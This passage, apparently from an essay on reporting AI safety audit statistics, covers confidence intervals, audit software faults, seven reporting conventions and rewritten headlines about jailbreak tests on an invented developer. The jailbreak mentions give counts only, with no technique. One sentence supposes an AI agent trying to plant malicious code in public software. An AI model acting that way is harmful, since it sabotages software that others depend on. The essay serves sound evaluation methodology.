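If the 61 claims were independent, the exact confidence interval for the 21% rate would be 12% to 34%. But they come from 12 developers, about five claims each, and a company that describes one test badly may describe others badly too. If we guess a correlation of 0.3 between claims from the same developer, the sample is equivalent to about 27 independent claims, and the interval widens to roughly 9% to 42%, still below half. It is less clear what population the rate represents, because Chaudhury calls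 the audit a proof of concept and it depends on a custom scoring scheme. A claim that fails the scheme may still be true. The 21% therefore supports the statement that readers could not check most of these 61 claims, but not that developers' claims are mostly false.

### Choices that a published number hides

A complete report can still contain a wrong number, as Li and colleagues found when they checked their own perturbation audits on five safety benchmarks and two small open models. A perturbation audit edits test questions and checks whether the score changes only when it should. For example, the score should change if an edit reverses the right answer, but not if it only rewords the question.

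Several of the researchers' results came from software faults. On two benchmarks, edits to the answer labels never reached the scoring program, so every "edited" question was identical to the original. An earlier check at a different point in the software had put the share of identical questions at 0.2% and 1.8%. On one of these benchmarks, an older scoring program could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong. While fixing the first fault, the researchers introduced another that set some measured changes to exactly zero. They found it by inspecting the raw scores, and then labelled the whole study exploratory.

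Li and colleagues propose six checks that an audit should pass before anyone treats it as confirmed. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six, but that result was certain in advance because two of the checks were proposals that the researchers had not yet implemented. They also reported only faults they had met in their own work, so the study shows that invisible faults can occur but does not estimate how often. A confidence interval would not reveal these faults, but a positive control might, because a broken test should fail to find a problem that the testers know is there.

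### Seven conventions

The cases in earlier sections went wrong in a small number of ways, and a short list of conventions would prevent most of them.

| Convention | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Give the count before any percentage | A reader takes 75% to rest on hundreds of cases when it rests on four |
| Name the trial unit | A writer counts 200 attempts by four teams as 200 independent trials |
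| Add an interval or a bound, with its method | A reader takes the observed rate for the true rate, or a clean result for a rate of zero |
| List every audit begun, including those unfinished or unpublished | Favourable reviews appear and unfavourable ones vanish |
| State who chose the cases, and by what rule | Readers apply a rate from unusual cases to ordinary ones |
| Fix the comparison in advance, or label it exploratory | A writer searches many differences and reports the largest |
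| Reserve "trend" for at least five comparable points | One pair of models becomes evidence about all models |

Listing audits when they begin needs more cooperation than the other six. Even evaluators who value openness decide case by case what to publish. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has released its own reports separately from developers and plans to continue "when necessary and helpful". That policy is sensible for a single report, but a reader who wants a rate also needs to know how many assessments there were. A dated list giving each assessment's developer, subject and current status would be enough, without revealing any findings.

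Fixing a comparison in advance also means deciding what to compare with. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) criticises expert red-team assessments by OpenAI and Anthropic for having no control groups, randomisation or predefined statistical thresholds. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects that red-team reports rarely measure what people could do without the AI system, for instance with an ordinary web search. Without that baseline, a count of harmful answers doesn't show how much the system adds. Testers who think of a good comparison only after seeing the results can still publish it if they label it exploratory and report how many other comparisons they tried. STREAM's request for results under alternative test conditions serves a similar purpose.

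Requiring five points before reporting a trend is a judgement, based on how often a trend would appear by chance. If nothing is changing, every order of results is equally likely, so three models would show steady improvement one time in six, four models one time in 24, and five models one time in 120. Five models also leave room for a small irregularity. Only 5 of their 120 possible orders (4%) are either steadily improving or one swap of neighbouring results away from it, compared with 4 of 24 (17%) for four models.

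The second reason is that the multiplier for a 95% interval around a fitted line's slope is 12.7 with three points, 4.30 with four and 3.18 with five, so most of the improvement comes by the fifth point. The third reason is that, although a minimum of 20 models would be safer, tests and models change so fast that few series would ever reach it.

A writer should have at least five points before using the word "trend", though four or eight would also be a reasonable minimum. Five points do not prove that a trend exists. The points must be comparable, with the same test, tools and definition of success, and the writer should not choose the models after seeing their scores. If models are released six months apart, collecting five points takes two years, unless testers return to older models with current tools. Until then, a writer can still say that one named model did better than another.

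### Three headlines rewritten

The examples below concern an invented developer called Northlake. The first one reports a favourable rate from four reviews.

The headline "Northlake chatbot passes 75% of independent safety reviews" could be rewritten as "Three of four outside teams find no serious fault in Northlake's chatbot; the fourth gets it to give forbidden answers." The text below it could read, "Northlake commissioned five reviews of version 2 and chose the reviewers. One team has not yet reported. If more teams of this kind reviewed the same version, the share with a favourable verdict could be anywhere from 19% to 99% (exact 95% interval)."

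The new headline gives the same rate and adds the most useful finding, which the percentage had hidden. Readers can also work out from the text that the final count will be three or four of five.

The next one reports a clean result.

> Before: Northlake's new model is jailbreak-proof, tests show
>
> After: Testers find no universal jailbreak in 300 random attacks on Northlake's new model
>
> Text below the headline: Software drew the attacks at random from a fixed pool, so probably fewer than 1% of the attacks in that pool would work (one-sided 95% bound). The same search found 12 universal jailbreaks on an older model with known weaknesses. Testers did not try attacks that adapt to the model's answers. This was the only search they began.

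The bound applies to only one pool of attacks, so it doesn't support calling a model "jailbreak-proof", which would mean it resists every possible attack. The older model is a positive control. Without it, a reader couldn't tell whether the result was due to a strong model or a weak search.

The last one reports an improvement between two models.

The headline "Jailbreaks fall by two-thirds as AI models get safer" could instead read "Attackers break Northlake's new model in 2 of 20 attempts, compared with 6 of 20 on its predecessor." The text below it could explain that one team attacked both models with the same tools and time limit, and chose this comparison before it started. It could add that the success rate was 20 percentage points lower on the new model, with a 95% interval from 43 points lower to 5 points higher, so the difference could be chance.

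A fall from 30% to 10% is a two-thirds reduction, but reporting only "two-thirds" leaves out both rates and the small number of attempts. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.24 for the difference. The phrase "as AI models get safer" also implies a trend, although the comparison covered only two models.

### Urgent warnings and readers who skip the interval

Reporting intervals with rates need not bury urgent warnings, because one example is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. If an AI agent has tried to plant malicious code in public software, a headline about wide intervals would distract from the danger. Kaur calculates that if a test would produce such a finding by mistake with probability ε, one reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model can do it by 1/ε, or 20 if ε is 5%. Writers should put what happened in the headline and state in the text whether anyone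 has reproduced it.

Including the interval with a rate often makes the warning stronger. One failure in five audits is 20%, but the exact interval runs from 0.5% to 72%, so the fault could be present in most similar systems. An alarming result from a few cases can also easily justify delaying a release, even when it is much too weak to establish a rate. Kaur ties the evidence needed for release to the harm of being wrong. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a company should hold the model back whenever the chance that it is unsafe exceeds about 1%.

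The other objection is that readers ignore intervals, and many probably do. Even the trained psychologists whom Tversky and Kahneman questioned put too much faith in small samples. For this reason, the conventions put the count first and the interval second, so a reader who stops after "three of four" still learns that there were only four reviews. Journalists who shorten the story may keep the count because it is part of the headline, although nobody appears to have tested this for AI audits. The interval is mainly for people who will compare the result with another or base a decision on it. A writer with room for only one should give the count, because readers can calculate the interval from "three of four", which they could not do from 75% without knowing the number of reviews.
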